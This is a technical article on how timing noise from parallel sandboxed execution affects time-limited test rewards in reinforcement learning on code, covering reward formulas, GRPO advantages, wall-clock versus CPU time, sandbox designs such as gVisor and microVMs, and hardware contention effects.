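# Timing noise when sandboxed programs run in parallel during reinforcement learning on code

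## How a time limit enters the reward

In reinforcement learning on code, a language model writes programs for problems that come with tests, and training makes it more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. Passing usually means printing the right output within a time limit. Most programs print the same output on every run, but their running time varies with the machine, the clock and whatever else the machine is doing. The same program may take 1.9 seconds on one run and 2.1 seconds a minute later, so it would pass a 2-second limit the first time and fail it the second. This unwanted variation is called timing noise, and training on code is prone to it because hundreds of programs or more can run at the same time.

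Nobody reads these programs before they run, and some will loop forever, fill the memory or try to delete files. Each one therefore runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits its time, memory and access to the rest of the machine.

### From a problem to a verdict

A typical programming contest task is to count the pairs that add up to a given target in a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers. The model is given the problem statement but not the tests. It might answer eight times, and the answers differ because each word is chosen partly at random. Each attempt, including the scored program it produces, is called a rollout.

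Software then extracts the program from each answer, runs it on the hidden tests and returns a verdict: accepted, wrong answer, runtime error (the program crashed) or timeout. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox system that does this in five stages. A load balancer picks a machine, the machine extracts the code, a dispatcher wraps it to suit the type of test, the tests run in parallel, and a checker compares the outputs with the expected ones. There are separate time limits for compiling the program, for each test and for the whole session. All of them use wall-clock time, meaning elapsed real time.

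Contests have time limits because a program can give the right answer with an algorithm that is far too slow for large inputs. The simplest program for the pairs problem compares every number with every other. With 200,000 numbers that makes about 20 billion comparisons, and Python, at very roughly ten million simple steps a second, would need more than half an hour. A better program goes through the list once, looking up in a table how many earlier numbers would complete a pair, and finishes in well under a second. On a test with ten numbers the two programs look equally fast, so organisers add tests with large inputs and choose a limit that the better program should meet and the simplest one should miss by a wide margin. *RLAX* (2025), a paper on a large-scale training system, reports that a good contest problem usually has 10 to 100 tests, each with a limit of 1 to 10 seconds.

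In training, the time limit also stops a program stuck in an endless loop from occupying its sandbox indefinitely and holding up everything waiting for its verdict. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write code and another to write tests, gives this as the reason for its strict limit of 10 seconds. Limits chosen for throughput may differ from those the contest set. *RLAX* allows 10 seconds for each run of a program on a test. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) allows 10 seconds for each small test and 30 for a medium-sized one, and runs the largest test only on programs that have passed all the others.

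### Why one timeout costs the whole reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to turn test results into a reward in about twenty lines of Python, meant as a teaching sketch. The code puts the program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a limit of 3 seconds, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if they don't. A timeout also returns 0, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish a slow program from a wrong one.

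With $K$ tests, and $s_k = 1$ when the program passes test $k$ and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_1 = s_2 = \dots = s_K = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A program that passes fourteen tests and times out on the fifteenth gets the same reward as one that crashes on its first line. Some training recipes use −1 instead of 0 for failure, but they still give all failures the same reward.

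Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes would soften the effect of a timeout, since one timeout among fifteen tests would lower the reward by only a fifteenth. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared this partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward across three base models and two training algorithms, and found no reliable gain. In the main comparison, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved 40.6% of test problems on a single try, and the model trained with partial credit solved 40.9%. With sixteen tries per problem, the figures were 57.6% and 55.6%. Partial credit gave more varied rewards, as intended, but the updates from partly correct programs often pointed in different directions and cancelled out.

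Li and colleagues explain that partial credit can reinforce brute-force programs that pass most of the tests. They weren't studying timeouts, but the explanation applies directly to them. The slow program for the pairs problem might pass twelve small tests, time out on three large ones, and collect 80% of the reward for an algorithm the limit was meant to reject. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a single timeout removes the whole reward, which makes the limit effective against slow programs but also means that a correct program loses the whole reward if it is timed out by mistake.

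Training systems try to keep infrastructure failures from affecting the reward. The system in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives zero to answers it cannot score, but retries when the checking service is unavailable. *Code-A1* retries a failed execution up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts, before it gives a reward of zero. A timeout on an overloaded machine may not trigger such safeguards, because the sandbox has worked and returned an ordinary verdict that appears to be about the program.

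### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem every rollout may earn it, and on a hard one it may be a rare success worth learning from. The common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which came out of work on mathematics problems in 2024), deals with this by comparing rollouts on the same problem. For $N$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the centred advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

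$$A_i = r_i - \mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j .$$

The original version also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards, plus a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon} .$$

Training raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero. A clipping rule limits how far the model's probabilities move from those that produced the rollouts.

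Suppose that three of the eight programs for the pairs problem pass, two give wrong answers, one crashes and two use the slow method and time out. The average reward is 0.375. Each passing program gets an advantage of +0.625 and each of the other five gets −0.375, whatever the reason for its failure. The division by $\sigma$ matters most when one rollout stands apart from the rest:

| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Centred: pass / fail | Divided by σ: pass / fail |
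|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 3 | +0.63 / −0.38 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation roughly triples the size of the advantage for a lone failure among eight rollouts, from −0.88 to −2.65. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Because each advantage is measured against the group average, a wrong verdict on one program also shifts the advantages of the other seven.

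### How many programs run at once

DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2025, is a well-documented early case. Luo, Tan and colleagues, from the open-source project Agentica and the cloud company Together AI, trained it for two and a half weeks on 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors, using 24,000 problems. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. Together AI's *Together Code Interpreter* (2025), which announced the service that ran the programs, describes running unit tests across batches of 1,024 problems at once. A program earned the full reward if it was correctly formatted and passed all 15 sampled tests, and nothing otherwise.

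It's less clear how many programs were running at any one instant. In the same announcement, the project's leads mention "over 100 concurrent coding sandboxes" and thousands of evaluations a minute. The figures are consistent if 1,024 was the batch size and fewer sandboxes processed each batch. With one program per problem, a batch would require up to 15,360 separate test runs.

According to *DeepCoder-14B*, an Analytics Vidhya article about the model, the team chose those 15 tests because they were the most challenging, judged by the complexity of their input. Tests with large inputs are also likely to run longest, so this selection probably favours the tests on which a time limit has most effect. *RLAX* warns against sampling tests at all, because a wrong program can easily pass a small selection. Its own set of problems from the contest site Codeforces has 449,797 tests for 9,096 problems,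 or about 49 each. Using more tests checks correctness more strictly, but it also gives a correct program more chances to be slowed down, exceed the time limit and lose the whole reward.

Batches of about a thousand programs are still common in 2026. Li and colleagues used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, which makes 1,024 programs. Zheng and colleagues used a batch size of 128 with 8 rollouts per question, which also makes 1,024 if the batch size counts questions. On 8,192 Python problems, their system handled 39.31 tasks a second on one machine with 64 processor cores, compared with 24.73 for the code checker in verl, a widely used training library. On three machines, it handled 62.10 tasks a second, about 1.6 times the single-machine rate. At the single-machine rate, 1,024 programs would take 26 seconds.

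Much of that speed comes from running many programs at once and running each program's tests in parallel. Zheng and colleagues want to use the ordinary processors that sit beside the expensive chips running the model. These processors are often mostly idle during training, so running the programs on them costs little. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* instead describes running all checks on a separate cluster, where they never compete with the model for memory.

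### The main study of timing noise in training

Most of the direct evidence on timing noise in this kind of training comes from one study, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), by a team from Meta's research group FAIR, the French institute Inria and Université Paris Dauphine. The team wanted to train models to write programs that are fast as well as correct, so they needed running times they could trust. They cleaned up 12,275 contest problems collected by DeepMind into a set of 2,723 called DMC-Optim. For each problem they generated extra tests of correctness and a separate group of tests with larger inputs, meant to take longer to run. In 1,302 of the problems, running times varied enough from test to test to be useful for timing. They used 1,000 of these for training and 302 for evaluation, all with solutions in Python. Their version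 of GRPO takes 16 rollouts per problem, gives incorrect programs a reward of −1, and centres the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. Programs could run in a local sandbox on the training machines, which were also running the model and coordinating the rollouts, or on a remote execution service, a separate group of machines that only runs programs. The remote service gave each test 1 GB of memory and at most 10 seconds, and sent back a verdict and a duration.

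## Which time is counted, and what the sandbox adds to it

The duration a sandbox returns can be either wall-clock time or CPU time. Wall-clock time is elapsed real time. CPU time is the time processor cores spend executing the program, including the work the operating system does for it. When a program pauses for half a second, its wall-clock time grows by half a second and its CPU time stays the same. When it computes on two cores at once for half a second, its CPU time grows by one second.

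A limit of 2 seconds is therefore a different rule on each clock.

### How Linux keeps the two totals

To measure wall-clock time, a sandbox on Linux normally reads the monotonic clock, which counts forward from an arbitrary starting point. The clock that gives the date and time of day is less suitable because a system correction can make it jump during a run, which would change the measured time. To enforce a wall-clock limit, a parent process starts the program, waits for it to finish and kills it if the time runs out first.

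CPU time comes from the scheduler, the part of the Linux kernel that decides what runs on which core. A program consists of one or more threads, each of which can occupy one core at a time. Whenever the scheduler takes a thread off a core, it adds the time the thread spent there to the thread's total. That total has two parts: user time, for the program's own instructions, and system time, for the kernel's work on the program's requests. These requests, such as reading a file or asking for memory, are system calls. If thread $i$ has user time $u_i$ and system time $s_i$, then for $n$ threads on $m$ cores

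$$T_{\text{CPU}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i + s_i) \le m \, T_{\text{wall}} .$$

For a program with a single thread, the difference between the two clocks is the time it spent waiting.

On Linux, the function getrusage returns the user and system CPU time of a process (a running program with its own memory) and of any child processes that have finished. The setting RLIMIT_CPU makes the kernel send a warning signal and then kill the process once it has used a given amount of CPU time. This limit can only be set in whole seconds. It also applies to each process separately, so a program that splits into four processes can use about four times the limit.

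Control groups close that gap. The kernel adds up the resource use of all the processes in a group, so CPU time spent by child processes counts as well. The kernel can also limit a group to, say, one core's worth of computing, but it has no setting that ends a group after a total of 2 seconds of CPU time. The sandbox must read the total repeatedly and kill the group itself. *CatJ* (2023), a small contest sandbox on the package site Lib.rs, reads CPU use from control groups, falls back to getrusage where it has to, and also sets a kernel limit on CPU time.

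### Four programs on two clocks

The figures in this table are made up to show how far the clocks can differ.

| What the program does | Wall-clock time | CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Computes for 1 s, sharing its core equally with another program | 2 s | 1 s |
| Sleeps for 5 s, then computes for 0.1 s | 5.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Computes for 1 s in each of four threads, on four free cores | 1 s | 4 s |
| Spends 0.2 s in its own code and 0.8 s in system calls that never wait | 1 s | 1 s |

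The program that shares its core would time out under a wall-clock limit of 1.5 seconds, even though its code is not at fault. A CPU-time limit doesn't count the second it spent waiting, but it protects the program only partly, because other programs can also slow it down while it is running on the core, which raises both its wall-clock time and its CPU time.

A CPU-time limit is not enough by itself, because a program that sleeps, or waits for input that never comes, uses almost no CPU time and could hold its sandbox forever. Isolate, a contest sandbox by Martin Mareš and Bernard Blackham, therefore offers a wall-clock limit as well. Its manual, *ISOLATE(1)*, recommends CPU time as the main limit, with a much higher wall-clock limit as a precaution against sleeping programs. Contestants may see which limit they exceeded, since the *Contest Rules* for the 2026 European Junior Olympiad in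 Informatics (eJOI) list "Execution timed out" and "Execution timed out (wall clock limit exceeded)" as separate verdicts.

Under a wall-clock limit, a program with four threads can do up to four times as much work as a single-threaded one if four cores are free. A CPU-time limit removes this advantage because it counts the time used on all four cores. The standard Python interpreter executes Python code in only one thread at a time, but numerical libraries such as NumPy can spread some operations over several cores even if the programmer didn't request it. The same Python solution can therefore have different wall-clock times in sandboxes with one core and with eight.

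Capping the control group at one core's worth of computing makes a program with four busy threads run in bursts. The kernel usually enforces the cap in periods of 100 milliseconds, so the threads use up the allowance in 25 milliseconds and the kernel stops them all for the remaining 75. Isolate avoids this more simply, by not letting a program start extra processes or threads unless the organisers permit it. According to Isolate's manual, the time limit doesn't work with several processes unless control groups are switched on.

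For the program that mostly makes system calls, the clocks agree as long as the kernel can complete each call immediately. They differ when a call has to wait, for instance for a disk, and they can also differ when the sandbox passes the work to another process.

### Which clock contests and training systems use

In 2024, the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI) defined its time limits as limits on total processor time, which is also Isolate's recommendation. Some training systems use wall-clock time instead. Zheng and colleagues' sandbox uses it for all its limits, and Chambon and colleagues' local sandbox uses it for its timer. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on less common languages such as Lua and Fortran, has a sandbox with one timeout for compilation and another for each run. These are probably wall-clock limits too, since the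 usual library functions for running a program with a timeout measure wall-clock time.

Wall-clock limits are practical in training because they need no control groups, work the same way for any number of processes, and directly cap how long a program can hold up a batch. However, a training system may take a limit that a contest set in CPU time and apply it to wall-clock time, which also includes waiting. This hardly matters for a single-threaded program on an idle machine, but on a full machine the program must fit both its computing and its waiting into a limit meant only for computing.

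### When the timer starts and stops

Two sandboxes that use the same clock can report different times for the same program because their timers cover different parts of the run. After a training system submits a program, the program may wait in a queue, a sandbox has to start, the code may need compiling, and an interpreter such as Python has to load. The program then reads its input, does its work and prints the answer, and the training system receives a verdict.

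In the local sandbox of Chambon and colleagues, a training worker sends a program and a batch of inputs to a Python runner. The runner operates under Bubblewrap, a tool that uses Linux's isolation features to restrict what a program can see and do. It compiles the program once, then runs it on each input in turn within the same process, supplying the input through standard input. The timer starts after compilation and measures each input separately, so the measured time excludes sandbox start-up and compilation.

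Running all the tests in one process saves time but makes them depend on each other. Python keeps a library in memory after the first import, so if a program imports a large library, the first test includes the time to load it and later tests may not. Global variables and caches can also survive from one test to the next. A test's measured time then depends partly on its place in the batch.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues instead include the interpreter's start-up in each test's measured time but exclude the container's. Each container keeps a small control program running. It writes the candidate program to disk, compiles it if necessary, and launches it with an ordinary command for every input. The team keeps a pool of containers running because starting a fresh one takes about a hundred times as long as reusing one. If the timer also covered container start-up, programs would be penalised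 for arriving when no running container was free.

Contest organisers were concerned about start-up time long before it affected training. Java programs run inside a virtual machine that has to load first, and earlier reports had put the delay at up to a second. Merry and Hultquist (2011), in *Measuring the Startup Time of a Java Virtual Machine*, describe how the South African Computer Olympiad removed it from contestants' times. A helper program starts first, finds the contestant's code without executing it, and calls getrusage to measure the CPU time used so far. It reports the figure to the parent process, which subtracts it from the total. The delay was only about 70 milliseconds and varied little between programs or runs.

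The helper must not run any of the contestant's code before taking its reading, or contestants could do useful work uncounted. Compilation raises the same concern because C++ programs can do some calculations while they compile. CEOI gave compilation a separate limit of 10 seconds, and Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that Julia programs also needed a separate compile timeout, because some code could otherwise keep expanding forever.

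A constant delay of 70 milliseconds is harmless under a 2-second limit, but it makes up most of the measured time in short runs. On the remote service used by Chambon and colleagues, the median duration of the original contest tests was 65 milliseconds. In a typical problem, even the test at the 99th percentile took only 2% longer than the median. This small spread suggests that most of the 65 milliseconds was fixed overhead, such as starting Python. When the team compared stored durations with fresh ones from the same service, the best-fitting line had a constant term of 53 milliseconds, which they also took as a sign of fixed overhead. A delay of that size would make up at least half of the measured time in 75.9% of runs on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems with mostly short tests.

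They also ran the same generated programs in the local sandbox and the remote service. The results were close with a 10-second limit, but with a 0.1-second limit, the programs of one 32-billion-parameter model solved 17.91% of problems locally and 0.84% remotely. Part of the gap may come from the local timer starting late, and part from faster processors. A 0.1-second limit is meaningful only with a description of the timer.

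#### Output and late detection

Writing output can delay a program without using any of its CPU time. Programs often send their output through a pipe, a channel that on Linux normally holds 64 kilobytes. If the process at the other end is slow to read, the pipe fills up and the program has to wait, a delay that only a wall-clock timer counts. To stop programs from printing gigabytes before their time is up, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kill any program that overflows a 5-megabyte buffer.

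The process that detects timeouts can also make the end of the run uncertain. In the local sandbox of Chambon and colleagues, this is a parent process that waits for the runner to respond. The parent needs a core too, and on a busy training machine it may get one late. If it then checks the deadline first, it may reject a program that finished in time but whose response it hadn't yet read. If it checks for a response first, it may accept a program that finished slightly late. Comparing the recorded duration with the limit avoids both errors, provided that whatever recorded the duration wasn't delayed as well.

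Isolate checks a running program's total time against the limit about ten times a second and again when the program ends, so a program that exceeds the limit between two regular checks still gets a timeout. The extra time option lets programs run slightly past the limit before isolate kills them, so organisers can see how long a program that just missed the limit needed.

### How fine the clock is

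Older contest systems had coarser timers. More than ten years ago Jarekczek, a user of the contest site Codeforces, tried to write the fastest solution to a problem and found that all the leading submissions had the same time, 15 milliseconds. Other solutions had times close to multiples of 15. Codeforces judged submissions on Windows, and commenters traced the pattern to the Windows timer, which ticked every 15.6 milliseconds. An operating system that measures CPU time in ticks counts each whole tick toward whatever is running when it occurs, so a 5-millisecond program would often get a time of zero and sometimes 15. Finer timers existed, but one commenter pointed out that they measured real time, and contests needed CPU time.

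Linux had a milder version of the same weakness. In *Fairness of Time Constraints* (*Olympiads in Informatics*), Mareš (2011) wrote that the kernel's record of each process's time was mostly accurate only to a single tick, on the order of milliseconds, and that the kernel seldom assigned time correctly when it briefly switched to one of its own background processes and back. Current kernels usually timestamp each switch much more precisely, but they may still divide the total into user and system time by sampling at ticks.

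A step of 15.6 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 2-second limit, so resolution alone rarely changed a verdict even then. Resolution matters more for rewards that compare the speeds of two fast programs.

Some programs also read a clock themselves. neal, another Codeforces user, wrote a solution that kept improving its answer until 3.8 seconds had passed, just short of the limit. Several submissions failed with wrong answers after running for only about half of the 3.8 seconds on the failed tests. When neal ran the same code with the same input in the site's tool for trying out code, it used the full time and gave the right answer. The program's clock and the judge's evidently differed. In such programs, a timing error can produce a wrong answer instead of a timeout, so checking only timeouts for timing noise will miss it.

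### What each kind of sandbox slows down

The sandbox also changes how long the program takes. The main designs all let ordinary arithmetic and memory access run directly on the processor, and differ mostly in how they handle system calls.

| Sandbox | Who handles a system call | What tends to be slower | Where the extra time appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace container | The host's kernel | Little, apart from start-up | Mostly in the program's system time |
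| Container with a supervisor that inspects calls | A supervisor, then the host's kernel | Every inspected call | The program's wall-clock time, and the supervisor's CPU time |
| gVisor | A second kernel running as an ordinary program | System calls, file access, starting threads | The control group's total on the host |
| MicroVM | The guest's own kernel | Booting, disk and network access, first use of memory | Partly inside the guest, partly in a process on the host |

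A namespace container uses features of the Linux kernel to give a program its own view of files, processes and the network. Bubblewrap, isolate and the standard container runtime runc all work this way. The program still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, which handles them much as it would outside the sandbox and counts the time spent on them as the program's system time. Contention aside, wall-clock time and CPU time should both be nearly the same as without a sandbox.

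Inspecting every system call adds more time. The contest system that Mareš tested in 2011 stopped the program at each call and passed the call to a supervisor process for approval. He timed real submissions from the 2009 International Olympiad in Informatics with and without this check. The overhead was negligible on a task with small input and heavy computing, and just visible on a task with larger input files. It was very large on a task with about 100,000 queries per test, where programs had to send each answer before they could read the next query. It was large even when the queries came from a file, because the programs still flushed their output after every line, which took at least one system call per line.

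When Mareš compared the slow runs only with each other, however, their normalised standard deviation was around 0.02, about the same as for ordinary tasks. A sandbox can therefore make programs much slower without making their times much noisier. If every program runs in the same sandbox and the organisers set the time limit there, contestants may still get a fair ranking. The overhead becomes a problem when the limit was set without the sandbox but is applied to programs running inside it.

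gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, goes further than inspection. It puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the untrusted code and the host. This kernel intercepts system calls and carries out most of them itself, so an attacker has much less of the real kernel to attack. Each call takes longer as a result. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the difference is 2 microseconds. A Python program that prints 200,000 short lines and flushes each one makes 200,000 calls and loses 0.4 seconds, a fifth of a 2-second limit. If it lets Python collect the output in blocks of 8 kilobytes, it makes fewer than 200 calls and loses less than a millisecond. The two programs have the same algorithm and would look almost equally fast to someone reading the code.

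The second kernel's work uses the host's processors, so a sandbox that reads the control group's total from outside includes that extra time. A program that calls getrusage inside gVisor receives a figure based on gVisor's own accounting, which may differ from the control group's total.

### Tencent's comparison of gVisor with ordinary containers

The largest recent test of gVisor in this setting comes from Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train models that act as software agents. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 74,379 side-by-side comparisons of whether a case passed under gVisor and under runc. The cases came from ten datasets, most of them made of bugs and tests from real software projects.

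Under runc, 86.78% passed. Under gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% passed after the engineers fixed a series of incompatibilities, such as a missing system call for copying parts of files. On these figures, switching to gVisor has almost no effect on correctness.

After the fixes, gVisor passed about 186 more cases than runc on four datasets and about 90 fewer on three others. At least 270 or so cases therefore came out differently under the two systems, but most of these differences cancelled, leaving the totals nearly equal. Unreliable tests may explain many of the differences. About 13% of cases failed even under runc, and the engineers attribute these failures largely to unreliable tests, incomplete build environments and faults in the datasets. One test from the website generator Jekyll had roughly a one-in-three chance of failing wherever it ran, because its result depended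 on the random order in which the tests ran.

None of these results measure speed, because Tan and colleagues report pass rates but no totals for timeouts or running times. A program can run much slower and still pass if its time limit is generous, but a contest program that needs 1.9 seconds of a 2-second limit can't. However, most contest programs make few system calls compared with software that builds projects and manages files, so gVisor may slow them less.

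The individual cases contain some evidence about time. Tan and colleagues list differences in clocks and timers as a separate category, which covers the precision of CPU-time readings, the starting value of the monotonic clock, and variation in how long a program sleeps. They also found that slower system calls can expose existing faults. A build of the Thunderbird email app for Android often failed under gVisor because one part of the build tried to delete a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build also failed under runc in five of seven runs, and the engineers concluded that gVisor had made the collision more likely but had not caused it.

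A timeout in these tests could also have nothing to do with speed. One test from the file-sharing program Syncthing waited for a notification that a file had changed. gVisor never sent it, so the test would have timed out on any machine and with any time limit. The engineers fixed this by adding the missing notification.

Another fault could have distorted CPU-time readings. Each agent's container ran tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions. Because gVisor handled one system call incorrectly, tmux looped endlessly and used 96.6% of a core, compared with almost nothing under runc. If a sandbox had enforced its limit on the CPU time of the whole control group, tmux would have added nearly a second to the total for every second of the run. The control-group total is the right one for catching hidden child processes, but it also includes the sandbox's own helpers.

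### Virtual machines and stolen time

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly enough to serve as a sandbox. The best-known example is Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services. The program runs on its own complete Linux kernel (the guest kernel), which handles most system calls without involving the host, so computation and simple calls run at close to normal speed. Disk and network access are slower because they pass through simulated devices, and a program that touches a large block of memory for the first time may have to wait while the host provides it. Processes on the host do part of this work, and the guest's CPU-time totals don't include the time those processes use.

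Tencent chose gVisor over microVMs mainly because of cost. Tan and colleagues say that microVMs need physical machines, whereas gVisor runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines. Some cloud providers do allow one virtual machine to run inside another, but this usually reduces speed further.

Rented virtual machines add a source of delay that the sandbox can't control. A guest's processors are programs that the host schedules on real cores. When the host gives a core to another virtual machine, everything on the guest's processor stops, and the guest kernel can't directly detect the pause. In Linux, the time lost this way is called stolen time.

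Suppose a program needs 1.9 seconds of computing under a 2-second limit, and the host takes its processor away for 0.2 seconds partway through. The guest's monotonic clock keeps running, so the wall-clock time is 2.1 seconds and the program times out. Its measured CPU time may be either 1.9 or 2.1 seconds. Many hosts report to the guest how much time they have taken, and a guest kernel built to use that information can subtract it. Otherwise, the guest kernel counts the full 2.1 seconds between putting the program on a processor and taking it off. A CPU-time limit therefore protects a program from waiting behind others inside the guest, but may not protect it from waiting behind another guest.

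If the host reports stolen time, Linux keeps a running total for each virtual processor in /proc/stat, and the monitoring tool top shows stolen time in its "st" column. The total doesn't identify which program lost the time, but an increase during a run is a reason to distrust a timeout if the program only narrowly exceeded the limit.

A smaller version of this effect occurs on physical machines. Mareš describes how a computer's firmware can interrupt the processor to run its own routines without notifying the operating system, which then counts that time as part of whatever program was running. He says this is common on laptops and that people have seen it on desktops and servers too.

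The remote service used by Chambon and colleagues also runs on virtual machines. It assigns cores to individual jobs, so the programs do not share a core with one another or with the model. To prevent stolen time, the host's operator must also reserve physical cores for the virtual ones.

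## How programs running side by side slow one another

A machine that doesn't reserve a core for each job may run more programs than it has cores. The kernel then makes them take turns, so each program's wall-clock time includes time spent waiting for the others.

### Taking turns on too few cores

Suppose that 48 single-threaded programs are computing on 32 cores. The kernel runs a program for a few milliseconds, pauses it and gives the core to another, so on average each program gets two thirds of a core. A program that needs 1.4 seconds of computing takes about 2.1 seconds and misses a 2-second wall-clock limit. For $n$ busy single-threaded programs on $m$ cores,

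$$T_{\text{wall}} \approx T_{\text{CPU}} \times \max\left(1, \frac{n}{m}\right).$$

With 48 programs on 32 cores, a 2-second limit leaves room for only 1.33 seconds of computing.

The formula assumes that the programs share the cores evenly. If the kernel never moved a program from one core to another, 16 cores would have two programs each and the other 16 would have one. Of 48 identical programs, the 32 that shared a core would take 2.8 seconds and the other 16 would take 1.4. Linux does move programs to even out the load, but not instantly, so identical programs that start together can finish at different times.

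The load also changes during a run. When the model finishes a batch of answers, hundreds of programs may start almost at once, and the last few may run on a nearly empty machine. On a training machine, the processes that run the model and coordinate the rollouts also need cores, so cores can run short with fewer than 32 programs.

CPU time excludes the waiting, so it stays close to 1.4 seconds. It may rise slightly because each program that takes a turn replaces some of the data in the core's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The paused program has to fetch its data again when it resumes.

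### Stopping under a quota

A CPU quota can delay a program even when other cores are idle. Under a one-core quota, four busy threads running at once can each run for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The same limit applies when the threads belong to separate tests, and some training systems run a program's tests in parallel. Suppose a sandbox with a one-core quota runs four tests at once, and each needs 0.6 seconds of computing. Each test runs for 25 milliseconds per 100-millisecond period, so it needs 24 periods and finishes after about 2.3 seconds. All four miss a 2-second wall-clock limit. If the sandbox ran them one after another and timed each separately, each would take 0.6 seconds.

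A single-threaded program can't exceed a one-core quota on its own, but other processes in its sandbox can use part of that quota. The looping tmux process in Tencent's sandboxes used nearly a whole core. Under a one-core quota, it would have roughly halved the speed of any single-threaded program in the same control group.

With a smaller quota, the delay can depend on when the program starts. Half a core means 50 milliseconds of CPU time per period. A program that needs 60 milliseconds and starts at the beginning of a period runs for 50, stops for 50 and runs for another 10, so it takes 110 milliseconds. If it starts 40 milliseconds before the end of a period in which nothing has used the allowance, it can finish in 60 without stopping.

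### Why CPU time rises too

A CPU-time limit also counts time lost to slower execution. When a core waits for data from memory, the kernel treats the program as running, so the same instructions can use more CPU time on a busy machine than on an idle one. *Reliable Benchmarking* (2019), a paper on measuring the resource use of software, calls CPU time the more meaningful measure but warns that the machine's design can change it unpredictably.

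Two programs can slow each other by sharing a physical core. Many processors present each physical core to the operating system as two logical cores, which Intel calls hyperthreading, so a machine that reports 32 cores may have only 16. The two logical cores share the physical core's arithmetic units and, according to pyperf's *Tune the system for benchmarks*, a guide to timing Python code, its fastest cache. When both are busy, each program usually runs more slowly than it would alone, but the kernel still counts all of that time as CPU time for each program. Suppose two programs sharing a core together get 1.3 times as much done as one program alone. Each then runs at 65% of its normal speed, and a program that would use 1.4 seconds of CPU time alone uses about 2.15.

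*Parallel versions of the symbolic manipulation system FORM* (2010) reports timings for a long algebra calculation on a machine with 8 cores and 16 hardware threads. Up to 8 workers, the calculation sped up almost in proportion to the number of workers, and total CPU time hardly changed. Between 8 and 16, each additional worker helped much less, and total CPU time rose even though the calculation was the same. Above 16, total CPU time levelled off again, as one would expect when additional workers can only take turns on the hardware threads.

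#### Caches and memory

Programs on separate physical cores can also slow one another. Each core has its own small caches, but the cores usually share a larger cache and the connection to main memory. Suppose a program makes 10 million lookups in a 20-megabyte table. When it runs alone, the table may stay in the shared cache. When programs on other cores fill that cache with their own data, each lookup that has to go to main memory might take 70 nanoseconds longer. If all 10 million do, the program's wall-clock time and CPU time both increase by 0.7 seconds. A program whose data fit in its core's own cache slows down by almost nothing.

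Programs that read or write large arrays from end to end compete for memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can transfer per second. A few such programs can use all of it, which slows down every program that needs main memory.

Mareš's 2011 study in *Olympiads in Informatics* measured the combined effect on real contest programs. He ran submissions for two tasks from the 2009 olympiad one, two or four at a time on a four-core machine, so there were always enough cores. With four running at once, submissions for the task Raisins took almost 20% longer on average, and their times varied much more. A 20% increase turns 1.7 seconds into 2.04. The model solution for Raisins uses memory that grows with the fourth power of the input size. Submissions for Mecho, which needs much less memory, slowed down far less. Mareš suggests that they ran mostly from the cache, so the other programs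 affected them less.

Heavy memory use may also explain a complaint from step_by_step, a Codeforces user who submitted the same code four times. It passed once, in 2,620 milliseconds, and timed out three times, each on a different test. The third test took 2,137 milliseconds in the successful run and more than 3,000 in one of the others. The program used sets of 300 million bits, about 37 megabytes each, which is too large for many processors' caches. The user suspected these sets too, but it isn't clear from the post what else the judge was running at the time.

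Timing also varies on servers with more than one processor. Each processor has its own part of the memory and reaches the rest through a slower link, a design called NUMA (non-uniform memory access). Bergstrom (2011), in *Measuring NUMA effects with the STREAM benchmark*, explains that the link has less bandwidth than all the direct memory connections combined, so the machine can transfer more data in total when each program uses memory attached to its own processor. If the kernel moves a program to another processor, the program's data may remain in the first processor's memory and take longer to fetch.

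Separate memory can also reduce interference. When Mareš graded two submissions at once on a machine with two processors, the times varied much less than in his parallel runs on the four-core machine. They varied even less when he tied each grading process to one processor and its memory.

#### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency varies. Intel's Turbo Boost raises it above its base value when power and temperature allow, and the highest frequency available depends on how many cores are in use. A program can therefore slow down because other programs are running on other cores, even if those programs hardly use the shared cache or memory.

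*An extension to VORO++ for multithreaded computation of Voronoi cells* (2022), about software that divides space into cells around particles, shows how large this effect can be. In many of the timing results, parallel efficiency levelled off at about 80%, meaning that each thread did about 80% as much work per second as a single thread running alone. A comparison with Turbo Boost switched off suggested that changes in frequency explained almost all of the loss. When a processor runs at 80% of its usual frequency, a program that normally needs 1.7 seconds of computing takes about 2.1 seconds in both wall-clock time and CPU time, because CPU time counts seconds, not processor cycles.

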